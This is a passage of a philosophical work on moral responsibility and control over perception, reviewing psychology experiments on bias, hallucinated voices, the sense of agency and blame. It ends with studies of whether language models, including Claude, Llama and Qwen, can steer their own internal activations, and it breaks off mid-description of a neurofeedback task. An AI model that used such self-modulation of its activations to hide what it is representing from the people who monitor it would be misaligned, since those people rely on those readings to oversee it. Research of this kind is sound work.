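The same question arises about people who mistake a harmless object for a weapon. Keith Payne (2001) showed students a black or a white face for a fifth of a second, then a picture of a gun or a hand tool for another fifth, then a pattern that covered it. The students had to ignore the face and say what the object was. With unlimited time, they seldom made mistakes, but they identified guns faster after a black face. With only half a second to answer, they called tools guns more often after a black face than after a white one.

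Payne separated two influences on the answers. Let *C* be the probability that a student answers on the basis of the object itself. Let *A* be the probability that she answers "gun" when she fails to do that. Then:

*P*("gun" when shown a gun) = *C* + *A*(1 − *C*)

*P*("gun" when shown a tool) = *A*(1 − *C*)

The difference between the two probabilities is *C*. As an invented example, suppose that after white faces students say "gun" for 80 per cent of guns and 20 per cent of tools. Then *C* is 0.6 and *A* is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. If the percentages after black faces are 84 and 24, *C* is still 0.6 but *A* rises to 0.6. In Payne's actual results, the race of the face likewise changed *A* and left *C* much the same. The time limit reduced *C*.

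The equations do not show whether the bias arises in seeing or in answering. A student may have briefly mistaken a tool for a gun, or may have recognized the tool and pressed the wrong key. Payne, Yujiro Shimizu and Larry Jacoby (2005) tried to separate these possibilities by asking for a hurried answer and then a second one without a time limit. The second answers were mostly correct and showed little racial bias. If the students had seen the tool as a gun, they should have repeated the mistake. They had apparently seen enough to identify the object, but failed to use that information in time.

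Later researchers have used models in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches the threshold for either "gun" or "tool". A bias can move the starting point closer to "gun" before the object appears, or change how quickly evidence for "gun" builds up afterward. Only the second could be a bias in seeing, though it could also be a bias in interpreting what one sees.

The results differ between tasks. In Payne's task, Andrew Todd and colleagues (2021) found that a black face moved the starting point towards "gun". In a video-game task, where people decide whether to shoot a man holding a gun or something harmless, Timothy Pleskac and colleagues (2018) found that race affected the build-up of evidence. Both kinds of bias may occur, and the task may determine which has more effect.

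If the bias lies in the starting point, some of these errors fall outside the Stoic scheme. A student who presses "gun" and at once knows that it was a tool acted before she had accepted any appearance, true or false. Her control lies mostly in what she does beforehand, as in the case of the driver and the plastic bag. Todd and colleagues found that the bias was smaller when participants had to attend to the age of the face, or to a coloured dot on it, instead of its race.

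The participants in these experiments were pressing keys in a laboratory. A police officer on a dark street has more to fear, more training, and often more than half a second to respond. The experiments do not show what an officer saw on a particular night, but they make it less plausible that anyone whose error fits a stereotype must have misseen the object. They also support rules that give officers more time, such as keeping their distance or taking cover, because participants largely corrected the mistake when they had more time.

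### Who controls the voices they hear

Hallucinations might seem the clearest case of appearances that nobody can control, and some psychiatrists have defined them as uncontrollable. *Voluntary control of auditory hallucinations* (Swyer and Powers, 2020) traces the history of the definition. In the nineteenth century, Esquirol required only that a person be convinced that he was perceiving something when no suitable object was present. In the late twentieth century, Slade and Bentall added that he must be unable to direct or control the experience. On their definition, a voice that its hearer can switch off is not a hallucination, so no hallucination could be a counterexample to premise 3.

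Many people who hear voices have never been studied as patients. Swyer and Powers cite estimates that 7 to 15 per cent of the general population hears voices. To find voice-hearers who were not patients, the psychiatrist Albert Powers (not William Powers, the control theorist) looked among psychics who say they hear messages every day. *Varieties of Voice-Hearing* (Powers, Kelley and Corlett, 2016) compared 17 voice-hearers without a psychotic illness, 16 patients who heard voices, 16 patients who did not, and 18 people with neither voices nor illness. The psychics were more likely than the patients to say they could summon or stop their voices at will.

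Because psychics have an obvious motive to exaggerate their powers, the researchers gave the psychics and the patients tests that forensic psychiatrists use to detect defendants who pretend to hear voices. Medical Xpress (2016) reported that the two groups had similar scores. This is some evidence that the psychics did hear voices, but much weaker evidence that they could control them, because the tests are meant to detect false claims about hearing voices, not about stopping them. Hugrass and Crewther could watch their viewers' eyes, but Powers and his colleagues had no comparable way to check when a voice started or stopped.

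Swyer and Powers cite a review in which 10 of 12 comparisons also found more control among people who had not sought treatment, while the other two found no difference. The main weakness of this research is that researchers usually measured control with a single question in a clinical interview, and the interview's developers reported that the answers were unusually unreliable. *A synthesis of evidence on inhibitory control and auditory hallucinations* adds that such questions may mix the ability to suppress a voice with other forms of control.

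A newer questionnaire, which its developers tested on 318 people who often hear voices, measures separately how people try to control their voices and how far they succeed. People with more control tended to have a better quality of life, even after adjusting for symptom severity and what the voices said. Control is therefore less likely to be merely a sign of milder illness or kinder voices, but the finding does not show that gaining control makes people well.

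### Whether psychics and patients hear the same thing

The comparison shows what patients might achieve only if the two groups have the same kind of experience. They seem to in some respects. Baumeister, Sedgwick and colleagues (2017), in *Auditory verbal hallucinations and continuum models of psychosis*, reviewed 36 studies of healthy voice-hearers and found that their voices resembled patients' voices in loudness and in whether they seemed to come from inside or outside the head.

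The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann argues in *Diversity Within the Psychotic Continuum* (2016) that many hallucination-like experiences in the general population may come from the close attention to inner imagery that some religious practices encourage. *The Shaman and Schizophrenia, Revisited* gives the example of charismatic Christians who learn to scan their thoughts for words from God and practise imagining him sitting beside them. Those who pray more and become more absorbed in these scenes report more hallucination-like events.

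If a psychic's voices are vivid imaginings, it is no surprise that she can start and stop them. Patients with schizophrenia distinguish their own thoughts from their voices partly by whether they feel in control, so they seem to rely on something like Berkeley's contrast between seeing and imagining.

Luhrmann's objection weakens the inference from psychics to patients, but some patients report direct control too. In a 1994 study of 25 people with schizophrenia, which Swyer and Powers include in their review, Paul Chadwick and Max Birchwood found that some could start or stop their voices. Others have indirect control, for instance by turning their attention elsewhere or using techniques they learned in therapy.

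Psychics and patients who can control their voices usually describe developing that control over time. Trying to block a voice out does not seem to be the best method, because people who resist their voices tend to find them more powerful and intrusive. Luhrmann tells of a man whose voices ordered him to become a Buddhist. On the advice of a group for people who hear voices, he offered to read about Buddhism for an hour a day and say one prayer if the voices would leave him alone. They began to do so, and he was later able to reduce his medication. This is only one case, and he might have recovered anyway.

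Even if people can learn to control the voices they hear, those who have not learned are partly responsible for what they hear only if they could fairly have been expected to make an earlier choice differently. Few patients have heard of techniques for controlling voices, and a patient who believes that the voice is God's may see no reason to negotiate with it.

### Teaching people to hear a missing tone

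Powers and Corlett, with Christoph Mathys, also produced hallucinations in the laboratory. In an experiment published in 2017, they had 59 people watch a flashing checkerboard while listening to noise that often contained a faint tone. Participants pressed one button if they heard the tone and another if they did not, holding it longer the more confident they were. After pairing the tone with the checkerboard many times, the researchers left the tone out more and more often.

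People in every group sometimes reported the tone when it was absent. Those who heard voices in daily life made this error more often and with more confidence, whether or not they had a psychotic illness. Brain scans during these errors showed activity in regions that respond to real tones, which suggests that people were not simply guessing.

The researchers explained the results with a model in which perception combines what a person expects with what reaches the ears. Voice-hearers gave more weight to their expectations. Patients with psychosis, including those who did not hear voices, were also slower to learn that the checkerboard no longer predicted the tone.

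Participants in the experiment did not choose to hear the tone. They heard it because of an expectation they had picked up a few minutes earlier, and they probably could not have said how strong that expectation was. This fits premise 3 well. But how readily people revise an expectation in response to new evidence may matter more for agency than whether they chose it. The healthy voice-hearers misheard as often as the patients but revised their expectations more easily. If the same is true of voices in daily life, the two groups differ in something like responsiveness to reasons, although a tone in a laboratory is much simpler than a voice that gives orders.

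### Obeying a voice

The *Keal* judgment shows that English law does not excuse someone merely because he felt that a voice left him no choice. Studies of patients who hear voices giving commands give some idea of how often they obey.

Estimates of how often psychiatric patients obey hallucinated commands vary widely. John Junginger (1990) interviewed 51 patients who had recently heard commands, and 39 per cent said they had obeyed one. In a study of hospital patients by Mary Ellen Kasper and colleagues (1996), 84 per cent had obeyed a command within the past month. The figures differ partly because studies count different things. A total may include both harmless commands, such as to make a cup of tea, and dangerous ones, such as to stab someone, and people generally obey harmless commands more readily.

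Selection and misreporting make the figures even harder to interpret. Researchers usually find their participants in hospitals, and some patients are there because they did what a voice told them. People who ignore the commands they hear may never see a psychiatrist. Patients who hope to be discharged may also hide that they obeyed, and those facing criminal charges may blame a voice for something they wanted to do. None of these percentages is therefore a good estimate of how likely an ordinary voice-hearer is to obey.

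Even an exact figure for how many people disobey the commands they hear would not show whether a particular person could have refused. Suppose the figure is 61 per cent. The other 39 per cent may have had the same ability to refuse and failed to use it, or they may have heard voices that were harder to resist. A court that acquits or convicts a defendant because of what most patients do ignores the possibility that the defendant's voices were harder or easier to resist than theirs.

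The evidence about why people obey hallucinated voices is more useful. In Junginger's study, patients were more likely to comply if they could identify the voice or had a delusion related to what it said. Swyer and Powers note that people who think a voice is powerful are more likely to follow its commands. Alison Beck-Sander and colleagues (1997) reported that patients who felt some control over their voices were less likely to comply. These are correlations, and a person who has obeyed a voice may then decide that it must be powerful.

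A clinical trial by Birchwood and colleagues (2014) avoids part of this problem. It involved 197 people who had recently acted on voices' commands in harmful ways. Half received only their usual care, and half also received a form of cognitive therapy that helps patients to question the voice's power and test what happens if they disobey. After 18 months, 46 per cent of the usual-care group had complied with their voices, compared with 28 per cent of those who also had the therapy. Patients knew which treatment they were receiving, and some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

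If the result is sound, what some patients do depends on their beliefs about the voice as well as on its commands. The strong reading of premise 2, that the appearance alone determines the act, would then be false for at least some people with serious illnesses. The trial also shows that this kind of control can be hard to gain, since patients needed months of a therapist's help and more than a quarter of them still complied. A man who attacks his family before anyone has offered him such help has a better excuse than one who had learned to test the voice's threats and chose not to.

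### How much control is enough

In these studies, people have little direct control over what they perceive. They can mainly choose between ways of seeing a picture that the picture already allows, and some can start or stop a voice they hear, if their reports are accurate. People have more indirect control, since they can shift their attention, take more time or learn to treat a voice differently. Indirect control also varies more from person to person, because it depends on what people know and who has helped them.

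Neither kind has a threshold above which a person is responsible. Suppose something terrible followed whenever one of van Ee's six viewers saw the house. The viewer whose efforts made no difference could fairly say he had tried. The viewer who could raise or lower his share of time seeing the house by 25 percentage points or more might have to explain why he had not tried harder. But even he could not have avoided seeing the house entirely, and we cannot determine by measuring flips how much effort other people may demand of him, because that depends on what is at stake and what else he has to attend to.

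The experimenters also varied instructions, time limits and expectations, but they rarely varied participants' moral reasons for perceiving or acting differently. Fischer and Ravizza's test requires varying those reasons. To apply it to a patient who hears commands, a psychiatrist would want to know whether he refuses when the voice tells him to harm a child instead of a stranger, or when his sister begs him not to listen. A patient who obeys the voice when it tells him to make tea but refuses when it tells him to stab someone is responding to a moral reason, even if he has little control over what he hears.

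## Experiments and surveys on how people attribute actions, intentions and blame

Experimenters can falsify what people see of their own movements. Someone who is wrong about what her own hand is doing may seem worse placed than the nurse with the misprinted label, who at least knew that she was giving an injection. Psychologists study such mistakes in research on the sense of agency, the experience of producing an action oneself. Others have asked members of the public to judge characters in short stories, including some who were not consciously aware of what was in front of them.

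### Mistakes about one's own hand

In an experiment T. I. Nielsen published in 1963, people put on a glove and drew along a straight line while looking into a box. On some trials, a hidden mirror showed them an assistant's gloved hand where they expected to see their own. When the assistant's hand strayed from the line, they typically mistook it for their own and moved their real hand the other way to correct it. Some felt that their hand was moving against their will.

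Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod (1998) used a computer to control the deception more exactly. Their participants drew on a tablet they could not see and watched the line appear on a screen. They had to draw straight ahead, but the computer rotated the line by up to 10 degrees. People had little trouble making the line look straight, although they had to move their hand at an angle to do it. When asked which way their hand had moved, they mostly indicated a direction close to straight ahead. Andrea Slachevsky and colleagues (2001) used larger rotations and found that healthy people noticed something wrong at about 14 degrees on average.

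These people were controlling the direction of the line they saw, according to the test for the controlled variable, because their movements cancelled the rotation. They did what they intended and were mistaken only about how their hands moved, which is no reason to doubt that they were agents. A fast typist is responsible for the letters she types even if she cannot say which finger she uses for C. But if the slanting hand had knocked hot tea into somebody's lap, the person drawing would have had an excuse for the burn, because she did not know her hand was going that way.

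### Claiming an action that someone else performed

Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley (1999) tried to make people feel that they had intended something another person did. Each of 51 students sat opposite a partner who secretly worked for the experimenters. Both rested their fingertips on a small board on top of a computer mouse and together moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 toys. Every half minute or so, the student heard music, the signal to stop the cursor. The student then rated the stop on a scale from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop").

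The students also heard words such as "swan" through headphones. On four trials, the partner followed recorded instructions to force the cursor to stop on the swan or another toy. The student heard the toy's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it.

On average, the students rated these forced stops 52, compared with 56 for stops where the partner let them choose. They rated the forced stops higher when they heard the name 5 seconds or 1 second beforehand than when they heard it much earlier or after the stop. Wegner and Wheatley checked whether the words had led the students to steer towards the toys. When the students were free to choose, they stopped an average of 7.60 centimetres from a toy they had just heard named, and 7.83 centimetres from it when they had heard the name of something not in the picture. The difference was not statistically significant.

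Wegner and Wheatley concluded that people infer whether they willed an act. On their theory, a person feels that she caused an act if she thought of it just beforehand, the thought fits the act, and she sees no other likely cause. They argued that unconscious processes produce both the thought and the act, so people are wrong to believe that their conscious thoughts cause their actions.

The data are thin for such a large conclusion. The partner often could not force the stop as planned, so only 27 to 40 students gave usable ratings for each of the four timings, and only eight gave them for all four. Reimer (2020) raises a more basic objection in *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis*. The student and the partner were pushing the same board and responding to each other's pushes, so the student may have helped bring the cursor to the swan. When asked how much she intended the stop, she may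 have thought about how much her hand had contributed. She might then have overrated that contribution, but this would not be an illusion about whether her thoughts cause her actions. The check on free stops does not rule this out, because it shows only that hearing a word was not enough to draw the cursor to a toy.

Wegner described moving a joystick in a toy shop and thinking he was making a monkey jump over barrels, until he realised that the machine was only showing a demonstration. As Timothy O'Connor and Sven Walter pointed out, he did move the joystick, but he was wrong about what his movement achieved.

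Even if some of the students sincerely claimed an act to which they had contributed nothing, this would show only that the sense of agency can be mistaken, not that it always is. Similarly, the illusion of the unequal lines does not show that people never judge length correctly. Wegner and Wheatley themselves allowed that the apparent cause and the real one probably coincide some of the time. Reimer also cites Markus Schlosser, who argues that there is plenty of evidence that the brain processes underlying an intention help to cause the action.

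The more modest conclusion still matters for blame, because people treat the feeling of having done something as evidence that they did it. In *Everyday magical powers* (2006), people took part in a mock voodoo hex. They were more likely to believe that they had harmed their victim if the experimenters had first led them to think ill of him. People can therefore feel guilty about something they did not cause, much as a language model may identify text that someone else inserted into its output as its own. Feeling guilty can be weak evidence of guilt, as Augustine's peaceful conscience was weak evidence of innocence.

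People also mistakenly attribute their own actions to others. In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand of a disabled person at a keyboard. In the 1990s, some helpers typed accusations of sexual abuse against parents and sincerely believed the child was writing them, but controlled tests showed that the helpers had written the messages. Wegner and Valerie Fuller reproduced the mistake with students who thought they were sensing tiny movements in a partner's fingers and pressing "yes" or "no" on the partner's behalf. The partner heard none of the questions, yet the students answered 87 per cent of them correctly and gave the partner 37 per cent of the credit.

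A helper who typed a false accusation was its author, whether or not she felt she was. She may have had a good excuse the first time, since she did not know the words were hers. That excuse became much weaker once she carried on after hearing about the tests.

### Delusions of control

A typist with schizophrenia, whose case the psychiatrist C. S. Mellor published in 1970, said that her fingers picked up a pen but that she did not control them. She had a delusion of control, the belief that some outside force is directing one's movements. The best-known explanation, which Chris Frith and others developed, is that a comparison in the brain goes wrong:

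1. The brain sends a command to the muscles and keeps a copy of it.
2. It uses the copy to predict how the movement will look and feel.
3. It compares the prediction with what the senses report.
4. If the two match, the movement feels like the person's own. If they do not, the movement feels like something that is happening to her.

Frith and John Done (1989) found that patients who reported being controlled from outside were worse than other patients at correcting their mistakes in a video game when they could not see the results. They seemed to lack an internal record of what they were doing. Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues (2000) tested the prediction step with touch. Most people find their own touch less ticklish than the same touch from someone else, presumably because they can predict it. Patients with delusions of control or hallucinated voices found both kinds of touch about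 equally ticklish.

However, a failed comparison does not seem to be enough to cause the delusion. A man who trips over a kerb moves very differently from how he expected, but he doesn't conclude that somebody else is moving his legs. People with anarchic hand, a neurological condition, may find one hand undoing the buttons that the other has just done up. They usually say that the hand is out of control, not that somebody is controlling it. In Stoic terms, the two kinds of patient may experience similar appearances, but only the deluded patient assents to the thought that another agent is controlling his movements, so something besides the failed comparison has to explain his assent.

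Elena Daprati and colleagues (1997) showed people a gloved hand on a screen, which was sometimes their own and sometimes an experimenter's hand making the same movement. Patients with delusions of control mistook the experimenter's hand for theirs more often than healthy people did, which is the opposite of the typist's mistake. This suggests that such patients have trouble telling their own movements from other people's in both directions, and that the delusion is only one result of this difficulty.

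### Losing the feeling without losing the capacity

Patients can lose the sense of agency without losing agency itself, because they can still do what they set out to do. Sean Spence and colleagues (1997) scanned the brains of patients with delusions of control while they moved a joystick in directions they chose themselves. Although several felt that an alien force was directing their hands, the patients understood the instruction, made a series of choices and moved accordingly.

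The loss may still provide an excuse. A deluded patient might watch his hand reach for a knife and not try to stop it, because he is convinced that he cannot. If trying would have stopped the hand, he had control without knowing it, and his excuse is his false belief that he had none. A person with an anarchic hand, by contrast, lacks direct control over it, because it keeps reaching for the knife when she tries to stop it. She may still be able to seize it with her other hand.

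Whether the deluded patient is exempt from blame depends on whether moral reasons would change what he does, as with patients who hear commanding voices. He might try to stop if someone shouted that a child was in the way, even if he attributed the stopping to the alien force. We cannot tell from the typist's remark about her fingers whether she would have tried to stop after such a warning.

### Facts an agent sees without being aware of them

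Everyone sees some things without awareness. *Responsibility and Consciousness* (2022) notes that a visual pathway whose output never reaches consciousness generally guides routine and habitual actions. If people were responsible only for actions based on conscious perception, they would be excused for much of what they do while driving or cooking.

In *Does conscious perception render agents more responsible?*, Simmons, Krasich and colleagues (2025) ran three online studies of what the public thinks about this question. They compared readers' judgments of vignettes, short stories that differed in whether the character had perceived a relevant fact consciously or only unconsciously when deciding how to act. Some stories ended well and others badly.

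Readers held the character at least partly responsible for both good and bad outcomes even when he had not consciously perceived the fact he needed, but they held him more responsible when he had. This difference depended on the information being accurate and available to his senses. Reading the misprinted label with full awareness would presumably not change how responsible readers held the nurse.

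For bad outcomes, Simmons and colleagues also asked whether the character should have consciously perceived the fact, and whether he could have. These judgments mediated the effect, meaning they statistically accounted for at least some of the difference in responsibility. Suppose a warning light comes on while the nurse is watching her patient's face, and her brain registers the light without her becoming aware of it. If this pattern holds, people who think she could and should have noticed the light will blame her nearly as much as if she had, while those who think she was right to watch the patient will blame her less.

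These results don't show that the public rejects premise 1, which ties responsibility to control, because a judgment that someone could have noticed a light is a judgment about control. The readers seem to have counted the ability to notice as enough control, which is close to Henke's view of the umpire Joyce. However, the researchers varied what the character perceived, while they measured but did not vary the judgments about what he should have perceived. Some readers may therefore have decided first that he was to blame, and then concluded that he must have been able to notice.

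The writer of a story can also stipulate that a driver had no conscious awareness of a cyclist, but real perception is less clear-cut. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, people who were attending to something else denied having noticed an object, yet as a group they could report its location, colour and shape better than chance. They also tended to say "no" when they were unsure. A real driver who tells a court that he never saw the cyclist may therefore have been aware of something.

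### Consciousness, control and free will

The first experiment in Shepherd's *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility* (2014) varied both whether a man consciously saw the person he punched and what his character was like. The 166 participants read about Jim, who has no conscious vision on his right side but guesses correctly what is there. Jim loses 100 dollars at darts to a man called Larry. Larry then creeps up on him and silently sneers, and Jim punches him in the nose. Larry stands either on the side Jim consciously sees or on the other side. Some participants read that Jim was a violent man with "KILL" tattooed on his fist, and others that he was a docile man who gave money to pacifists.

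In the second experiment, 144 people read about a version of Jim who can see Larry but has an anarchic left hand. He throws the punch with either that hand or the hand he consciously controls. In the third, 179 people read about Sal, a humanoid machine that behaves exactly like a human being. Sal sees a man leave his wallet in a coffee shop and either returns it or steals it. Half the participants read that such machines are conscious, and the other half read that they feel and experience nothing.

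The table gives the readers' average agreement, from 1 to 6, that the character acted of his own free will.

| Story | Conscious version | Nonconscious version |
|---|---|---|
| Violent Jim, seeing Larry | 5.64 | 4.17 |
| Docile Jim, seeing Larry | 5.06 | 4.21 |
| Violent Jim, controlling his hand | 5.80 | 2.91 |
| Docile Jim, controlling his hand | 5.37 | 2.14 |
| Sal and the wallet | 4.98 | 2.97 |

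On average, readers still thought that Jim acted freely when he did not consciously see Larry, but not when he lacked conscious control of his hand. Consciousness accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in answers left unexplained by other factors in the design of the first experiment, and 79 per cent in the second. The comparison is rough, because different people read the two sets of stories, and 40 of the 99 people who read that Jim could not consciously see Larry still thought he was aware of punching him. Those 40 gave an average rating of 4.68, and the other 59 gave 3.85, still slightly above the midpoint. The public seems to regard losing control of a movement as a much better excuse than losing conscious sight of its target.

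Sal's case is more like an exemption. The nonconscious Sal notices the wallet and knows how to return it, so he is not missing a fact. Whether he returned the wallet or stole it, readers denied him free will because he has no experience at all. They gave similar answers about whether he was morally responsible.

Shepherd thinks this is a problem for Fischer and Ravizza, because a machine that behaves exactly like a person seems to recognise and respond to the same reasons. If so, the public requires more than responsiveness to reasons. But in the story, the nonconscious machines also "do not *consciously* deliberate", and some readers may have taken this to mean that Sal does not deliberate at all and only produces the outward behaviour. Those readers would have agreed with Fischer and Ravizza that responsiveness to reasons is what matters, but doubted that Sal had it.

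In the story of the anarchic hand, readers on average agreed that the violent Jim deserved blame for a punch he could not consciously control (4.23), but not that the docile Jim did (3.20). Shepherd suspects that readers wanted to blame a man who boasts about fighting. *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992) reports earlier evidence of such a motive. People read about a driver who had an accident while speeding home, and they named him as its main cause more often if he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents. Alicke (2000) argued that people who dislike someone review the evidence in a way that favours blaming him, including the evidence about how much control he had.

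### Biases that are unconscious or hard to control

The same doubt affects a study that appears to separate awareness from control. In *Do theories of implicit race bias change moral judgments?*, Cameron, Payne and Knobe had 92 students read about a white manager called John, or a similar character, who believes in equality but sometimes unfairly denies promotion to African Americans. In one version, he has an unconscious dislike of them that affects his decisions without his knowledge. In another, he is aware of a gut feeling of dislike and rejects it, but has difficulty controlling its influence. A third version gives no explanation. The researchers then repeated the experiment with another 92 students.

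In both experiments, the students held the manager less responsible if his bias was unconscious. They blamed him about as much for the gut feeling he struggled to control as for discrimination with no explanation.

The students' judgments of responsibility matched their judgments of control, as premise 1 would lead one to expect. When asked how far John could control the influence of his attitudes, students who had read about the stubborn gut feeling gave much the same answers as those who had read no explanation. The students thought he had less control if the bias was unconscious. The story also said that he had difficulty controlling his bias, not that he could not control it. The results therefore do not show that people reject premise 1 and care about awareness instead of control.

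It is unclear which judgment came first. Cameron and colleagues tested whether judging that John had less control led the students to assign him less responsibility, and whether the reverse was true. The data were consistent with both explanations. For judgments about John's intentions and his "true self", the data fitted only the second order, in which students decided how responsible he was and then drew conclusions about what he was like.

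These students would probably show some leniency to the man the AskPhilosophers reader imagined if he did not know he was biased. They would withdraw it once he discovered the bias, even if he then tried hard to see people differently and often failed. That seems too harsh on someone making a real effort, and it may rest on a mistaken belief that people can easily control whatever they are aware of. Van Ee's viewers were fully aware of how the cube looked and still could not stop it from flipping.

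### Rating machines as moral agents

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 people in the United States about real AI systems, rather than a fictional one like Shepherd's Sal. Their survey covered 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, including a plate, a rock, a chimpanzee, a corporation and an adult human. Each participant saw a picture and a short description of 13 of the 26 entities and rated them from 0 to 100. The researchers measured moral agency by averaging two ratings, how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome.

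Among the AI systems, a Tesla Full Self-Driving car scored highest for moral agency, at 54.6, and a Roomba robot vacuum scored lowest, at 23.2. An adult human scored 94.3 and a plate 9.3. The car's score did not differ significantly from the chimpanzee's, and ChatGPT's was about the same as a cat's.

People credited the machines with some ability to plan and control themselves but with almost no feelings. They thought ChatGPT was about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. Even so, the systems they credited with more feeling tended to score higher for moral agency, and this link was about as strong as the link between planning and moral agency. That roughly agrees with Shepherd's finding about Sal. One exception was Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, which scored highest of the 14 systems for planning and self-control but fairly low for moral agency. People were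 probably thinking partly about how much damage each system could do, since a car can kill someone and a program that cheats at a board game cannot.

The scores do not show that people regard the car as a moral agent in the full sense. Few people would resent a chimpanzee as they would resent a human attacker, and a plate, which scored nine out of 100, deserves no blame at all. People who say it would be wrong for a car to harm a person may only mean that the harm would be terrible, or that the car's makers ought to prevent it. Ladak and colleagues also worried that if the public attributes a good deal of responsibility to a self-driving car, the company that built it may escape some of its own.

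### What the public's judgments can establish

Most participants in these studies were American students or online survey respondents, who spent a few minutes judging invented characters or brief descriptions with nothing at stake. Ladak's sample matched the US population by age, sex and ethnicity, so it is a better guide to American opinion, but not to opinion elsewhere. A juror who has listened to a defendant for a week, or the victim's family, might judge differently.

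Shepherd says that popular views should not determine which theory of responsibility is true. But those views matter to philosophers who appeal to common sense. Much of the support for Premise 1 comes from the claim that nearly everyone finds it plausible, and anyone who relies on that claim should want to know whether people apply the premise when they judge particular cases. Results so far suggest that people do apply something like it, but readily judge that a person could have controlled something, especially when they already dislike him.

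When a good argument contradicts such judgments, the number of people who share them does little to answer it. A survey in Bodin's France would probably have found wide agreement that old women who confessed to flying with the Devil deserved to burn.

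## Experiments on whether language models control their internal states

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then revises these numbers, and the last layer's output gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The numbers the model computes along the way are called its activations. They depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are the settings it learned in training.

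Other people choose most of the text a language model receives. A developer writes standing instructions, a user types a question, and either may write the beginning of the model's answer. Researchers can also alter the model's activations directly. In concept injection, they add a pattern that represents a known concept, much as someone might use a device to alter what a nurse sees.

Premise 3 of the numbered argument, that agents do not control how things appear to them, therefore seems even more plausible for a language model than for a person. It is also easier to test in a model, because researchers can ask the model to change its internal state and then check its activations for the change, instead of relying on what it reports.

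### Copying a sentence while "thinking about" aquariums

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked Claude models to copy out a sentence and "think about" an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing it. In a comparison condition, Lindsey told the models not to think about the word.

To find out whether a model was representing aquariums, Lindsey first needed a pattern for the concept. He recorded the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about aquariums, and subtracted the average for similar requests about other words. Call the result *c*, and call the activations while the model copies the sentence *a*. He measured how closely they matched by the cosine of the angle between them:

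similarity = (*a* · *c*) / (|*a*| |*c*|)

This is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. As a baseline, he measured the similarity between *a* and the patterns for unrelated words.

Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, though most still represented it above the baseline when told not to. When older models were told to think about the word, it remained detectable in the last layer, just before the model produced its next token, but in newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1 it had faded to the baseline by then. The newer models could apparently represent the word without becoming more likely to write it.

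Promising a model a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as asking it to. When the model's reward or punishment depended instead on whether *the user* thought about aquariums, the difference between promising a reward and threatening a punishment was much smaller or absent. This suggests that the models were not merely responding to a pleasant word near "aquariums".

Lindsey's proposed explanation is that the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones probably carries a trace of many words in the prompt, whether or not they are useful. An instruction or incentive may mark a word as worth attending to, so that the mechanism carries a stronger trace of it. He suspects that this process developed because models often have to write about a topic on request, and he says it may not require introspection.

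### Instruction, mention and suppression

Mentioning a concept to a language model can have almost as much effect as asking the model to think about it, according to later work at Anthropic. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is newer than any model in Lindsey's experiments. It used a new method called the Jacobian lens, which finds, for each token in the model's vocabulary, the change in activations that would make the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to produce that token now or later. Researchers can then read a set of activations as a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce.

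When Sonnet 4.5 was asked to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting, "orange" topped the list in several layers. When it was asked to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. In the last few layers, the list switched to the next piece of the sentence being copied.

Without any instruction, the target word almost never reached the top of the list. It reached the top fairly often when the model was told to think about it, and sometimes, though less often, when the model was told to ignore it. Gurnee and colleagues compare this with the "white bear" effect, in which people told not to think of something think of it more than people given no instruction. The instruction "don't think about X" suppressed the concept less well than "ignore X".

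The aquarium result is less impressive because some of the apparent compliance may be the ordinary effect of reading the word. But that effect does not explain why models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, since both prompts mentioned it. It also does not explain the arithmetic result, because neither "nine" nor "seven" appeared in the prompt. The model evidently used the instruction to carry out a calculation while doing something else.

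Claude also seems to need an active representation of an answer in order to avoid giving it. Gurnee's team gave Claude a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. When they removed the pattern for "France" from the earlier relevant layers, Claude could still name France. But when it was supposed to avoid France, it failed about five times as often. This may be one reason telling a model not to think about something works badly.

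When the model is told not to think about aquariums while copying a sentence, a representation of aquariums remains detectable in its activations, but it copies the sentence without mentioning them. In that respect, it resembles a person who refrains from acting on an appearance that persists.

After the model failed to suppress a thought, words such as "damn" sometimes appeared in the Jacobian lens's list. These words could reflect a process that detects errors, but they are weak evidence of annoyance, because a model trained on human writing would tend to produce them at that point anyway.

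Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the paper and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one response, Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of language models, reports reproducing the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another company. He is convinced that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives useful access to it. But he expects the lens to miss some concepts and falsely indicate others, and he thinks some of the paper's finer conclusions may not hold for other models. A model could also have a working memory but little control over its contents.

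### Learning from feedback about activations

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted neurofeedback, a method from neuroscience, in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*. In one use of neurofeedback, a person looks at frightening pictures of spiders while watching a score that researchers compute from his brain activity. He tries to lower the score by any means he likes, such as imagining lovely spiders.

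Ji-An and colleagues gave models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families up to 256 sentences describing moral or immoral conduct, each with a label of 0 or 1. The labels showed where the model's own activations for each sentence fell along a direction the researchers had chosen. The model had to learn from the examples what the labels tracked, and then do one of three tasks:

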